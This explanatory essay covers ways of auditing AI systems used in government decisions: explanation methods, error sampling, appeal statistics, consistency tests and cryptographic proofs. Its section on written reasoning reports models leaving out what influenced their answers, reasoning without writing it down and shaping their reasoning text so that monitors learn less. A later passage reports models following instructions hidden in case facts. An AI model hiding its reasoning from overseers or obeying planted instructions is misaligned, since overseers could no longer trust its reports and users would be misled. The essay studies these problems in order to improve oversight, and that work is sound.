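An example adapted from the paper shows what both methods can miss. A city approves a new house if its plot has more than a 50% chance of absorbing the rain from a heavy storm. The true chance, as a percentage, is the plot's area in square metres divided by ten. The model's estimate rises twice as fast as the true chance until the plot reaches 500 square metres, then falls as fast as it rose.

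| Plot (m²) | True chance | Model's estimate | Warranted decision | Actual decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 240 | 24% | 48% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 260 | 26% | 52% | Refuse | Approve |
| 600 | 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |
| 740 | 74% | 52% | Approve | Approve |
| 760 | 76% | 48% | Approve | Refuse |

The owner of the 240-square-metre plot learns that 20 more square metres would have brought approval. The AI was right to refuse at 240 square metres, and its mistake is the approval at 260.

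The owner of the 760-square-metre plot learns that the city would have approved a plot 20 square metres smaller. This should look suspicious, because larger gardens absorb more rain, and the refusal is wrong. But the explanation can't prove that, since the city could reply that approving the smaller plot would be the mistake. The owner needs evidence about the ground, such as a drainage survey.

Suppose LIME varies the area of the 600-square-metre plot between 510 and 690 square metres, and its formula shows that each extra square metre lowers the model's estimate by 0.2 percentage points. The formula fits the model perfectly, but the estimate should plainly rise with area, so the model has a fault. All its decisions in that range are still correct, because its estimates stay above 50%.

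LIME can also miss a fault completely. At 500 square metres, the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other, so LIME gives area a weight of about zero even though area is this model's only input. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore prove their result about LIME only for cases where the formula's error is small compared with the variation that the weight accounts for.

### Four levels of challenge

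Freiesleben and colleagues rank challenges to a decision at four levels, with the strongest at the top.

| Level | What the challenger has shown | Suitable evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normative | The decision does not fit the facts | New facts that the system did not consider |
| Epistemic | The evidence did not warrant the decision | A corrected record, for example |
| Somewhere contestable | The system decides this case or a similar one wrongly | A counterfactual |
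| Somewhere inaccurate | The system misjudges the probability in this case or a similar one | LIME |

Only the top two levels give the city a reason to reverse the decision. Another method, *anchors*, looks for a few facts that are nearly always enough to produce the same decision in similar cases, and it gets no higher than the third level. Most models make errors somewhere, so proof of an error in the neighbourhood is weak evidence about one application. The proof also depends on the challenger's common sense being right. If larger plots in this city tended to have more paving, the negative weight might be correct.

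Explanations are still useful despite these problems. An applicant can use them to decide what to investigate, and an engineer who kept seeing the wrong sign on plot area would have good reason to repair the model.

### Reasoning written out in words

Many large language models write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. An official could read it and might spot, for example, that the system had applied the wrong drainage rule. How much this helps depends on whether the text reflects what drove the answer.

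In 2025 many researchers were cautiously hopeful about overseeing AI by reading its written reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a unique opportunity, but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the reasoning might not stay informative. In December 2025 Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed ways to measure how much a reader can learn from such reasoning. OpenAI's summary of that work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, concludes that reading the reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than watching only actions and outputs.

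An AI's written reasoning can still leave out something that influenced its decision. In the 2025 Anthropic paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, but a permit system could fail in the same way if it refused an application because of an earlier inspector's note and gave drainage as the only reason.

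*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes the steps a model took from the reasons for its answer. A permit system might accurately list every rule it checked but omit that the applicant's address was the deciding factor. An engineer looking for a miscalculation mostly needs the steps, while a resident who suspects discrimination needs the reasons.

Training can unintentionally make a model's written reasoning less informative. Developers usually reward a model for its final answer, but if the reasoning accidentally affects the reward, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this among several possible causes, along with reward misspecification, in which the reward does not match what the developers want.

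By late 2026 the evidence had become less encouraging. In May, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before release, warned that AI might become harder to oversee. Its report, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on interviews with 25 experts. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

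One of those changes is that models can do more reasoning without writing it down. The institute gave them mathematics problems and allowed no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems estimated to take about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). If a permit check needs less reasoning than that, a model may be able to do it without leaving any record of its reasoning.

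Models have also gained more control over what they write in their reasoning. Early in 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about the content of their reasoning, and took this as good news. Within months, tests showed that GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time for passages of roughly a thousand tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

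These results do not mean that the models routinely deceive their users. OpenAI said this about Astra, which also produced about half as many serious warning signs as its predecessor in a large simulation of coding work. The British institute's findings on control come from tests in which researchers explicitly told models what to leave out, and the institute has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

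Wang and colleagues' *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study from November 2026, examined the causes of the decline in monitorability. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, it compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and linked the decline to design choices, training methods and efforts to save computing power, as well as to greater capability. One such design change lets a model compute for longer before it produces each token, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, so more of the work can happen without being written out. However, in separate tests, models with more control over their text were no better at escaping monitors, so Wang and colleagues treat that control as an indirect sign of risk.

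Earlier OpenAI research suggests that a city could get more readable reasoning by using more computing power. A smaller model that writes at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and it is easier to check. The extra computing power matters to a company that handles millions of requests, but the imaginary city makes far fewer decisions and could probably spare it.

The city might not receive the full text of the AI's reasoning, though. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning and withheld the original, while Anthropic omitted the reasoning by default for some of its models. An official may therefore be reading one model's summary of another model's incomplete account. Commercial secrecy is also part of the reason the judgements are hard to understand.

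Even the full text of an AI's reasoning helps only if the reader recognises the problem in it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this as one of five conditions that must all hold before anyone can rely on written reasoning. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong, as it would be if a mistaken refusal letter looked normal. Most of this research concerns misbehaviour that looks deliberate, whereas a city would mainly be looking for honest mistakes. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes mistakes among the things that monitoring should detect, but says that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood.

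### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes between receiving a question and answering it. They look for patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, then alter a pattern to see whether the answer changes. If it does, they have evidence about what the answer depended on, which the model's own explanation of its answer can't provide. Cofone and Strandburg cite work of this kind by Anthropic and OpenAI when they argue that people exaggerate technical opacity.

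Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. So interpretability can sometimes show how a model reached a single answer and reveal that the model's own explanation is false. But the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and most permit applications are much longer than a sum. Newer tools may do better.

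Developers already use simpler methods of this kind as alarms. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that begins with *activation probes*, which detect specific patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then review the first model's reasoning and actions, and alert a person if necessary. A probe might show that a model represented an applicant's nationality while assessing a permit application. That would not prove that nationality affected the decision, and the probe could also miss such a representation.

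A city would also need access to the model's internal activity, which suppliers of closed models do not normally give customers. The city could run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, or ask the supplier to do the analysis.

Freiesleben and colleagues expect their conclusion to apply to interpretability methods too, although they did not analyse them. A perfect trace of the decision about the 240-square-metre plot would reveal the model's error about large gardens, but the refusal would still be right.

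## Can errors be measured from outcomes and samples?

Errors can be measured by checking a random sample of decisions and counting the mistakes. Auditors don't need to know how the system works to do this, so it is as easy for a black box as for a list of written rules. Cities more often judge a system by results that reach them anyway, such as successful appeals, but these are a much poorer guide because they come from an unrepresentative minority of decisions.

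### Deciding a random sample again

Suppose auditors draw 1,000 of the imaginary city's 100,000 yearly decisions at random, and experts decide each case again from the same file without seeing the system's answer. They find 10 errors, so the best estimate of the error rate is 1%. A different 1,000 files might have contained 6 errors or 15, so the auditors also calculate a 95% interval, using a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of samples. Here the interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, or roughly 500 to 1,800 errors a year.

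The precision depends on the number of files in the sample and hardly at all on the size of the city. The experts would have to read about four times as many files to halve the width of the interval. If they found no errors in 1,000 files, the true rate could still be 0.3%, since a system with that rate would produce a sample with no errors about one time in 20.

Experts make mistakes too, and these distort the estimated error rate most when real errors are rare. Suppose experts review about 1,000 decisions, of which 10 are wrong. If they wrongly object to 1% of the correct decisions, they will report about 10 false errors alongside the 10 real ones, and the estimated rate will be double the true rate. A second panel should therefore review every decision the experts objected to, which is only about 20 files in this case. Competent people will still disagree about some files, and the auditors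 should count those separately.

Experts who see only the file will also miss any error that comes from the file. An expert who relied on the database, which had no record of the parking garage's repair, would probably have closed the garage too. To find false records, auditors have to telephone the owner or visit the site for at least part of the sample.

### Rare types of case

Suppose 100 of the year's decisions concern houseboats, and the system gets every one of them wrong. Each houseboat case has a 1% chance of being in a random sample of 1,000, so the chance that the sample contains none of them is about

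0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. Even if one does turn up, it will look like an isolated mistake.

Auditors can deal with this by sampling each type of case separately. Ten houseboat files would be enough to notice the problem. Even if the system got only half of the houseboat cases wrong, the chance that all ten files were correct would be less than one in 1,000.

The auditors then have to scale each result to the number of cases of that type. Suppose they find 8 errors in 900 ordinary files and 10 errors in 10 houseboat files. The error rate in the sample is about 2% (18 errors in 910 files), which is too high because houseboats are heavily overrepresented. Scaling up gives about 888 errors among all ordinary cases and 100 among all houseboat cases, for an overall rate of about 1%.

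Speed cameras on English motorways had a rare fault of this kind. An independent review led by Tracy Westall found that 154 cameras had wrongly activated 2,650 times between 2021 and 2025, according to Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas* (2026). Electronic signs on these roads change the speed limit with the traffic, and the cameras sometimes failed to register a rapid change. The fault affected fewer than 0.1% of activations. A random sample of 1,000 would have had at least a 37% chance of missing it, but auditors who concentrated on the moments just after a sign changed would have been much more likely to find it. A member of the public had dashcam footage that showed the mismatch between sign and camera, and Westall thought the problem might otherwise have stayed hidden.

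Singapore's traffic police caught a simpler fault within weeks. A contractor who replaced some hardware set three cameras to a limit of 70 km/h on a road where the limit was 80. The Straits Times' *TP to void demerit points, refund motorists after over 1,500 speeding tickets* reports that the police found the error in a regular audit and cancelled 1,523 tickets. Comparing each camera's setting with the road's limit is enough to find this error, whereas the English fault appeared only when the limit changed quickly.

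Sampling by type works only if the auditors think of the right types. They can get ideas from complaints or from tests with constructed cases, but they may not think of houseboats, for example, until a houseboat owner complains.

### Error profiles

A city can know a system's overall error rate accurately without knowing whom the errors affect. A system's *error profile* is how its errors divide between false positives and false negatives, and among groups of people. Suppose two systems each review 10,000 households that receive a benefit, 9,000 with steady wages and 1,000 with irregular earnings. Each system makes 100 errors, so both are 99% accurate.

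| Error | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cuts off a qualifying household with steady wages | 18 | 10 |
| Cuts off a qualifying household with irregular earnings | 2 | 70 |
| Pays an unqualified household with steady wages | 72 | 18 |
| Pays an unqualified household with irregular earnings | 8 | 2 |

System A wrongly cuts off 20 households, 0.2% of each group. System B wrongly cuts off 80, including 7% of the households with irregular earnings but only about 0.1% of the others. System A costs the city more in undeserved payments, so a council that cared mainly about its budget might prefer System B, and it could truthfully tell residents that the two were equally accurate.

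Auditors need larger samples to measure a profile than to measure a single rate. A random sample of 1,000 of System B's decisions would include about 100 households with irregular earnings, and about 7 of those would be wrongly cut off. The 95% interval for that group's error rate would be wide, from roughly 3% to 14%, but it would be enough to show that something is wrong.

Cofone and Strandburg would treat a lopsided error profile as a warning sign rather than proof of illegal discrimination. If a system's errors fell mostly on one side or on one group, the law would presume that the agency should disclose more, unless the agency could explain the pattern. It might have a good explanation, such as a threshold for closing garages that the city set low on purpose.

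### Decisions that leave no outcome

A city can check some decisions by waiting to see what happens. If it approves a building and the roof leaks, it learns something about the approval. But if it refuses a building, nobody builds it, and the city never finds out whether it would have been sound. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, in which the system's own decisions determine which cases have a result to check.

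Inspections have the same problem. Suppose a system chooses 200 of a city's 1,000 restaurant kitchens for inspection, and inspectors find that 60 of them (30%) are dirty. The city still doesn't know how many of the other 800 kitchens are dirty, so it can't tell whether the system found most of the dirty kitchens or only a few. If it retrains the system on these results, the system will learn mostly about the kinds of kitchen it already selects.

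The city can estimate how many dirty kitchens the system missed by sending inspectors to a random 100 of the 800. If they find 5, the best estimate is about 40, with a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 90. Inspectors will find nothing on most of those 100 visits, so a manager who wants every inspection to produce a violation will be tempted to cancel them.

Random checks are acceptable here because a kitchen inspection does little harm. A city could not approve a random sample of rejected building plans to see which buildings collapsed, so for those decisions it has to rely on experts to re-examine the plans.

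### What random tax audits revealed

The US federal tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), audits some taxpayers at random to learn how accurate tax returns are in general. These random audits helped researchers explain a racial disparity in the agency's ordinary, targeted audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits to estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

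The IRS does not record race, so the researchers had to estimate it. From each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood, they calculated a probability, b, that the person was Black. Let Y = 1 if the IRS audited the person and Y = 0 if it did not. One estimate of the audit rate for Black taxpayers is then

Σ bY / Σ b

where Σ means adding up over all taxpayers. For everyone else, the formula uses 1 − b in place of b. A person with a 60% probability of being Black counts as six-tenths of a Black taxpayer and four-tenths of another. This blurs the two groups together. It makes the gap look too small if, among people with the same b, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often.

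The second method fits a straight line to the audit rate against b and estimates the gap as the difference between the line's values at b = 0 and b = 1. This overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, the IRS more often audits those with a higher b. That could happen if people with distinctively Black names also tend to have lower incomes.

The researchers tested both conditions by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, in which people had stated their race. Both conditions held, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates of 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. Both estimates are larger than the audit rate for all taxpayers, which was about 0.5%.

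The IRS knows whom it has audited, so random audits weren't needed to measure this gap, but they helped explain it. Black taxpayers might have underreported more tax, which could have justified the difference. Ordinary audits could not settle this because they covered only people the agency already suspected. The researchers therefore used 71,878 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the agency had picked at random and examined almost line by line.

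The researchers focused on people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. The IRS largely automates the choice of which claimants to audit. The researchers divided claimants into ten bands by how much tax they had underreported. In every band, the IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate than other claimants, so differences in underreported tax did not explain the gap.

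The researchers then simulated different ways of choosing whom to audit. An algorithm designed to find the most underreported tax of any kind would have picked Black claimants less often than others. One designed to find only overclaimed credits would have picked them more often, and the IRS has said that its main audit programme for these claimants looks for overclaimed credits. The largest underreported sums came from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants' returns appeared more likely to break the rules about which children a person can claim.

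So the disparity came largely from the goal the agency had chosen. A more accurate predictor of overclaimed credits could still have left much of the gap in place. Audits chosen under the alternative goal would find more unpaid tax, but each would cost more, because checking a business's accounts takes longer than checking whether a child lives with a claimant. The researchers also found evidence, which they describe as only suggestive, that the prediction model added to the disparity.

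Some of the researchers worked for the government, and the team could see data that the IRS used to select people for these audits, so this was not quite an outside audit. Confidentiality rules still limited what they could publish. A university team studying a city's permits would rarely get so much access.

The 2023 version had some effect. That May, Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, wrote to the Senate that the agency's own initial findings supported the conclusion that it may audit Black taxpayers at higher rates. Elzayn and colleagues published the final paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

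### Why successful appeals do not measure the error rate

Few cities run random checks, but nearly all count appeals. In Adelaide, Australia, the city council uses camera cars and software called Park Safe to spot illegally parked vehicles, and two staff members check the evidence before it issues a fine. The council has withdrawn about one in four of the parking fines drivers have challenged since June 2024, according to HeadTopics' *Adelaide Council Parking Fines Withdrawn At High Rate Amid Oversight Concerns*, which draws on Daily Mail reporting. The council replied that, after a review, it had withdrawn less than 1% of the 11,068 Park Safe notices it issued in the first three months of the 2026–27 financial year.

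Both figures can be true. If drivers challenge 4 of every 100 fines and one of those challenges succeeds, the council withdraws 25% of the challenged fines and 1% of all fines. The two figures also cover different periods, and only the first includes fines from inspectors on foot.

Neither figure is an error rate. The council withdrew some fines out of leniency, for instance when a driver had stopped because of a medical emergency, even though the camera may have recorded the car correctly. Other drivers pay wrong fines because contesting them would take too much time, so those errors are not counted.

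Adelaide City Council (2025) publishes a dataset of every parking fine from the past three years, with payments and current status, and rewrites it each month because a fine's status can change. Researchers could save the monthly copies and follow one month's fines until nearly all the disputes had ended. They would then know how many of those fines the council withdrew, but they would still need the photographs to judge whether a car had been parked illegally.

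Western Australia's experience shows why it helps to wait. The state began using AI cameras to detect seatbelt offences in October 2025. Bunch reports in *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* that it had issued more than 53,000 fines by the following April. Drivers had appealed 3,381 of them, and the state had cancelled roughly 2,050, or about 60% of those appealed. The police minister, Reece Whitby, pointed out that this was less than 4% of all the fines and said the "vast majority" were accurate.

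By September the state had issued more than 81,000 fines and drivers had overturned about 5,700, or 7%, according to the motoring site WhichCar. That share had nearly doubled in five months. Some of the increase may reflect the time that disputes take. If so, Adelaide's figure for its most recent notices could rise too.

Whitby's conclusion depends on how many of the drivers who did not appeal were wrongly fined. Suppose that every cancellation in April corrected a real error, and that the state had wrongly fined the other drivers a tenth as often as those who appealed. That would add about 3,000 wrong fines, and the error rate would be about 9.5%. The rate would be lower if many of the fines were cancelled out of leniency. We can't tell from the number of appeals which is closer to the truth.

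Some of the cancellations may not have been due to camera errors. Police dropped hundreds of cases because they could not prove that drivers knew their passengers were not properly belted, for example when a child had briefly put the sash under an arm.

Julie Freeman, the opposition's spokeswoman on road safety, asked the government how many cases it had withdrawn after drivers challenged them in court, and why. According to Freeman (2026), in *AI Camera Fines Dropped*, the minister said the question was too complex to answer. Freeman has a political interest in making the cameras look bad, but without those numbers nobody can tell how many cases were withdrawn because the camera was wrong and how many because the offence was hard to prove.

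The number of penalties withdrawn can be a poor measure of how many were wrong, as a case in South Australia shows. In November 2026 the police said they would withdraw 8,383 speeding fines because they had not tested their mobile cameras at the time the Australian Standard requires. They insisted that the cameras were accurate and that the drivers had been speeding. Another 70,184 drivers had already paid and will not get refunds, according to HeadTopics' *SA Police withdraw 8,383 mobile speed camera fines worth $4.7 million*. The police are withdrawing about 11% of the fines from that period. If the police are right about the speeds, hardly any of the fines were wrong on the facts. But many of the paid fines may have had the same legal defect as the withdrawn ones, so the 11% mostly reflects how many drivers had not yet paid.

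A city could get a better estimate by drawing perhaps 1,000 unchallenged fines at random and having experts examine the photographs. Experts could do the same for the challenged fines and record whether each withdrawal corrected an error of fact, corrected an error of law or was an act of leniency.

### What to divide the errors by

In Los Angeles, cameras in police cars read passing number plates and compare them with lists of wanted vehicles. When a plate matches, an alert appears on the police car's computer. The police department's civilian watchdog, the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, examined alerts from August and September 2025. Its *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) counted 161 alerts in which the camera had read the plate correctly but the car turned out not to be stolen. Over the same period, police recovered 337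 stolen vehicles after alerts.

The inspector general's 161 cases were alerts, and officers may have cleared up some of them before stopping anyone, but 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* presented them as stops of innocent drivers. One likely cause of mistaken alerts is an out-of-date record, since a plate can stay on a list after the police return the car to its owner. The consequences can be serious, because in 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests, officers used high-risk tactics, which typically involve drawn weapons and calls for backup.

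The size of the problem depends on what one divides the 161 cases by.

| Divide 161 by | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Those 161 alerts plus the 337 recoveries | 32% |
| 5,911 different plates that set off alerts | 2.7% |
| About 50,180 alerts, including duplicates | 0.3% |
| 210.6 million plates read | 0.00008% |

The smallest result is the least useful because nearly all of those 210.6 million readings were of cars that set off no alert. The total also includes readings from cameras on poles, whose alerts the inspector general did not analyse.

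The first result is the closest measure of what matters to an officer, how often an alert about a stolen car is wrong, but it leaves out most of the alerts. For 4,575 of them, officers confirmed the plate and the system recorded "no action taken", which it also records when an officer enters nothing. Nobody knows how many of those cars were stolen. For another 1,182, officers entered an action that did not match what happened. The categories add up to more than 5,911, so some cases presumably appear twice. The inspector general warned that the data were not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

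The 161 cases also exclude plates that the cameras misread, stolen cars that they failed to recognise, and the results of alerts from the roof-mounted cameras on about 140 police cars, which the department does not record. The true proportion of false alerts could be well above or below a third.

When Western Australia's police tested facial recognition in public places, they chose the denominator that made the error rate look lowest. They divided nine false matches by 1.38 million scanned faces and reported a rate of 0.00065%, according to UA.News' *Western Australia Police scanned 1.38 million faces in trial*, which cites The Guardian. The system's alerts contributed to 122 arrests, contacts with 146 registered sex offenders and ten welfare checks. If each of those came from a separate alert, about 3% of the alerts with a known result were wrong. Neither percentage includes people on the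 watch list whom the cameras failed to recognise.

The Los Angeles inspector general recommended a standard way to record every traffic stop that begins with an alert. That would fix the figures for stops but would not cover the alerts that officers ignore. The department could pick a few hundred of those at random and have a clerk look up whether each car was really stolen at the time.

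## What can auditors learn by testing the system?

Auditors can submit made-up cases and prove that a system contradicts itself, even if nobody knows the right answer to any of them. This is most useful when the system is very capable, because experts with worse judgment than the system can't reliably grade a random sample of its decisions but can still see that two answers conflict. What else auditors can learn depends on how much the operator shows them and whether they test the system the city uses.

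### Looking for contradictions

Suppose a city requires garages to stand at least two metres from the property boundary, and its system approves a homeowner's plan for a garage three metres away. An auditor submits altered copies of the application.

| Change to the application | What the new answer should be |
| --- | --- |
| None | The same |
| The description, in different words | The same |
| The applicant's name | The same |
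| Four metres from the boundary instead of three | Still an approval |

If the system refuses the garage at four metres, one of its two answers is wrong, though the auditor can't yet tell which. In general, the auditor looks for a rule of the form

P(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂)

which means that if two applications are related in one way (P), their correct answers must be related in another (Q), whatever those answers are. In the last row, P is "the same garage, but further from the boundary" and Q is "if the first deserves approval, so does the second".

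Software engineers used this idea, which they call metamorphic testing, before *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied it to systems that outperform their judges. Leela Chess Zero plays chess better than any human, so people can't reliably check its assessment of a position. But any beginner knows that rotating the board changes nothing if there are no pawns and no castling. Leela scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Across 200,000 such positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed its score by more than 0.5 in about 180 cases (0.09%). Letting Leela examine eight times as many continuations before scoring each position reduced the failures only by a factor of three to seven. A program that bred awkward positions found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random testing.

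The researchers also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions about 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases the model denied bail, but granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse.

That model is long obsolete, but later ones have had similar trouble with law. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on 500 hard questions from real cases. The models sometimes gave different answers about which side should win when asked exactly the same question again, even on the setting that makes their answers most repeatable.

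An auditor can also change the law given to the system while keeping the facts the same. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, replaced the statute or precedent behind a verdict with an unrelated one, and concluded that citing an authority is weak evidence that the verdict depends on it. A city that plans to rely on links between findings and regulations may have the same problem. They also hid instructions in the facts of the case, and the five main models followed them 73% to 96% of the time. An auditor of a permit system could plant a harmless instruction in a set of drawings and see whether the system follows it.

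Some contradictions are worse than others. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) scores them by the profit that a bettor could make for certain by trading on them. Suppose a system gives a probability p that a parking garage has a serious fault and, when an auditor asks separately, a probability q that it has none. The two should add up to 1. If they don't, the guaranteed profit in a standard kind of betting market is

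V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The paper counts a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly what a system gets for answering 55% to both questions. The same ten-point discrepancy is more serious near certainty. Answers of 1% and 89% score nearly 0.06.

Tests like these raise false alarms if the change wasn't harmless. Moving the homeowner's garage away from one boundary might bring it too close to a protected tree. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 tests on three older language models. In the full study, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), researchers checked 967 of the apparent contradictions by hand and found that about 62% were real faults. Some of the false alarms occurred because rewording had changed the meaning or because both answers were acceptable. Tests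 with known right answers found more faults overall, but the contradiction tests found some that the other tests missed.

The main limitation of these tests is that a system can be consistently wrong and still pass. A system that refuses every houseboat application will also refuse the reworded ones, and one that approves everything would pass every test in the table. Fluri and colleagues warn that a model that passes simple checks may still be untrustworthy.

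A supplier could also improve a system's score without making it much more consistent. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, strong contradictions between opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between differently worded versions of a question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Auditors therefore have good reason to keep some tests secret from the supplier.

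### What more access adds

Reporters needed only a public web page to catch New York's MyCity chatbot giving conflicting answers about housing vouchers. They couldn't find out why the answers conflicted or how many landlords had acted on the wrong answers.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What the auditor still can't tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries only | Contradictions, and wrong answers to questions with known answers | What caused them, and how many residents they affected |
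| Logs and documents as well | Which version handled a real case, which records it read, and what the city tested before launch | Whether the documents describe the system accurately |
| Model, code and data as well | Which facts carry most weight, which groups the training data neglects, and whether a repair works | Whether the records are true and the goal is right |

Access to the inside of a model can make the same test much more powerful. Fluri and colleagues studied a model that predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. When they reworded a fact chosen at random, the model's verdict rarely changed. When they instead used the model's internal numbers to find the fact it weighted most heavily and reworded that one, half of the "no violation" verdicts flipped.

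Documents alone can be enough to find serious problems. A Dutch state audit, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), examined nine government algorithms and found that six did not meet its standards. Outsiders often wait a long time for anything beyond documents. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years pursuing the training data, model file and code of one European city's system for scoring welfare recipients.

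### Checking that it is the same system

An operator could let auditors test a well-behaved system and use a different one on residents. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, using software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A city might also mislead its auditors by accident if the supplier updates the model a week after the audit.

Auditors can make it harder for the system to recognize tests by sending some test cases through the ordinary application form under invented names. They can also pick past decisions at random and rerun them, although a model that varies its answers won't always reproduce the original decision.

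Cryptography offers stronger evidence. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, proposed that agencies commit to a rule before they use it. The city takes the file that contains its rule, r, and a long random number, k, and puts both through a public formula called a hash function, H. It publishes the result:

c = H(r, k)

Nobody can work out the rule from c, and the city can't find a different rule that produces the same c. If a resident later sues, the city gives r and k to the judge, who repeats the calculation. If the result matches c, r is the rule the city committed to.

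The city can use a *zero-knowledge proof* to convince people who never see the rule behind c that it produces this decision when applied to this applicant's file. Such a proof is a calculation that shows a statement to be true without revealing anything else. New York could use the same approach for the random numbers in its school assignments. It would commit to a number of its own and then combine it with one drawn in public, so that officials couldn't keep rerunning the lottery until a particular child won.

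These proofs used to be impractical for large models. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports a proof, generated in under 15 minutes, for a run of a language model with 13 billion learned numbers. Many current models are far larger, and an agent may run its model dozens of times to process one permit. A city could save work by making a cryptographic commitment to every decision and proving only those that auditors then choose at random. If the city rents a model, the supplier would have to make the commitments.

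A valid proof shows that the city applied its rule to the file, but the rule could still be unlawful, and the file could still omit the repair that made the parking garage safe.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam gave outsiders unusually deep access to a system that it had tried hard to make fair. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review story republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and that more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share finding real problems, and hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

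Smart Check was a model whose workings could be inspected. It used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so its scores could have reflected any prejudice among the investigators. The training cases were also unusual. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

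To test for bias, the city had to decide what to measure. Lighthouse's figures for the first version of the model show how much this choice matters.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, out of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
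| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. By these figures, the city's staff thought that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others in this data merited investigation. When groups differ like that, an imperfect model can't treat them equally on every measure. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

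The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts check the results, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few governments do. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

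The data scientists then reweighted the training data. They gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among past applications that had merited investigation, and did the reverse among those that had not. The gap nearly disappeared, but Lighthouse found that the change had widened another gap that the city had not checked for, between full-time parents and everyone else.

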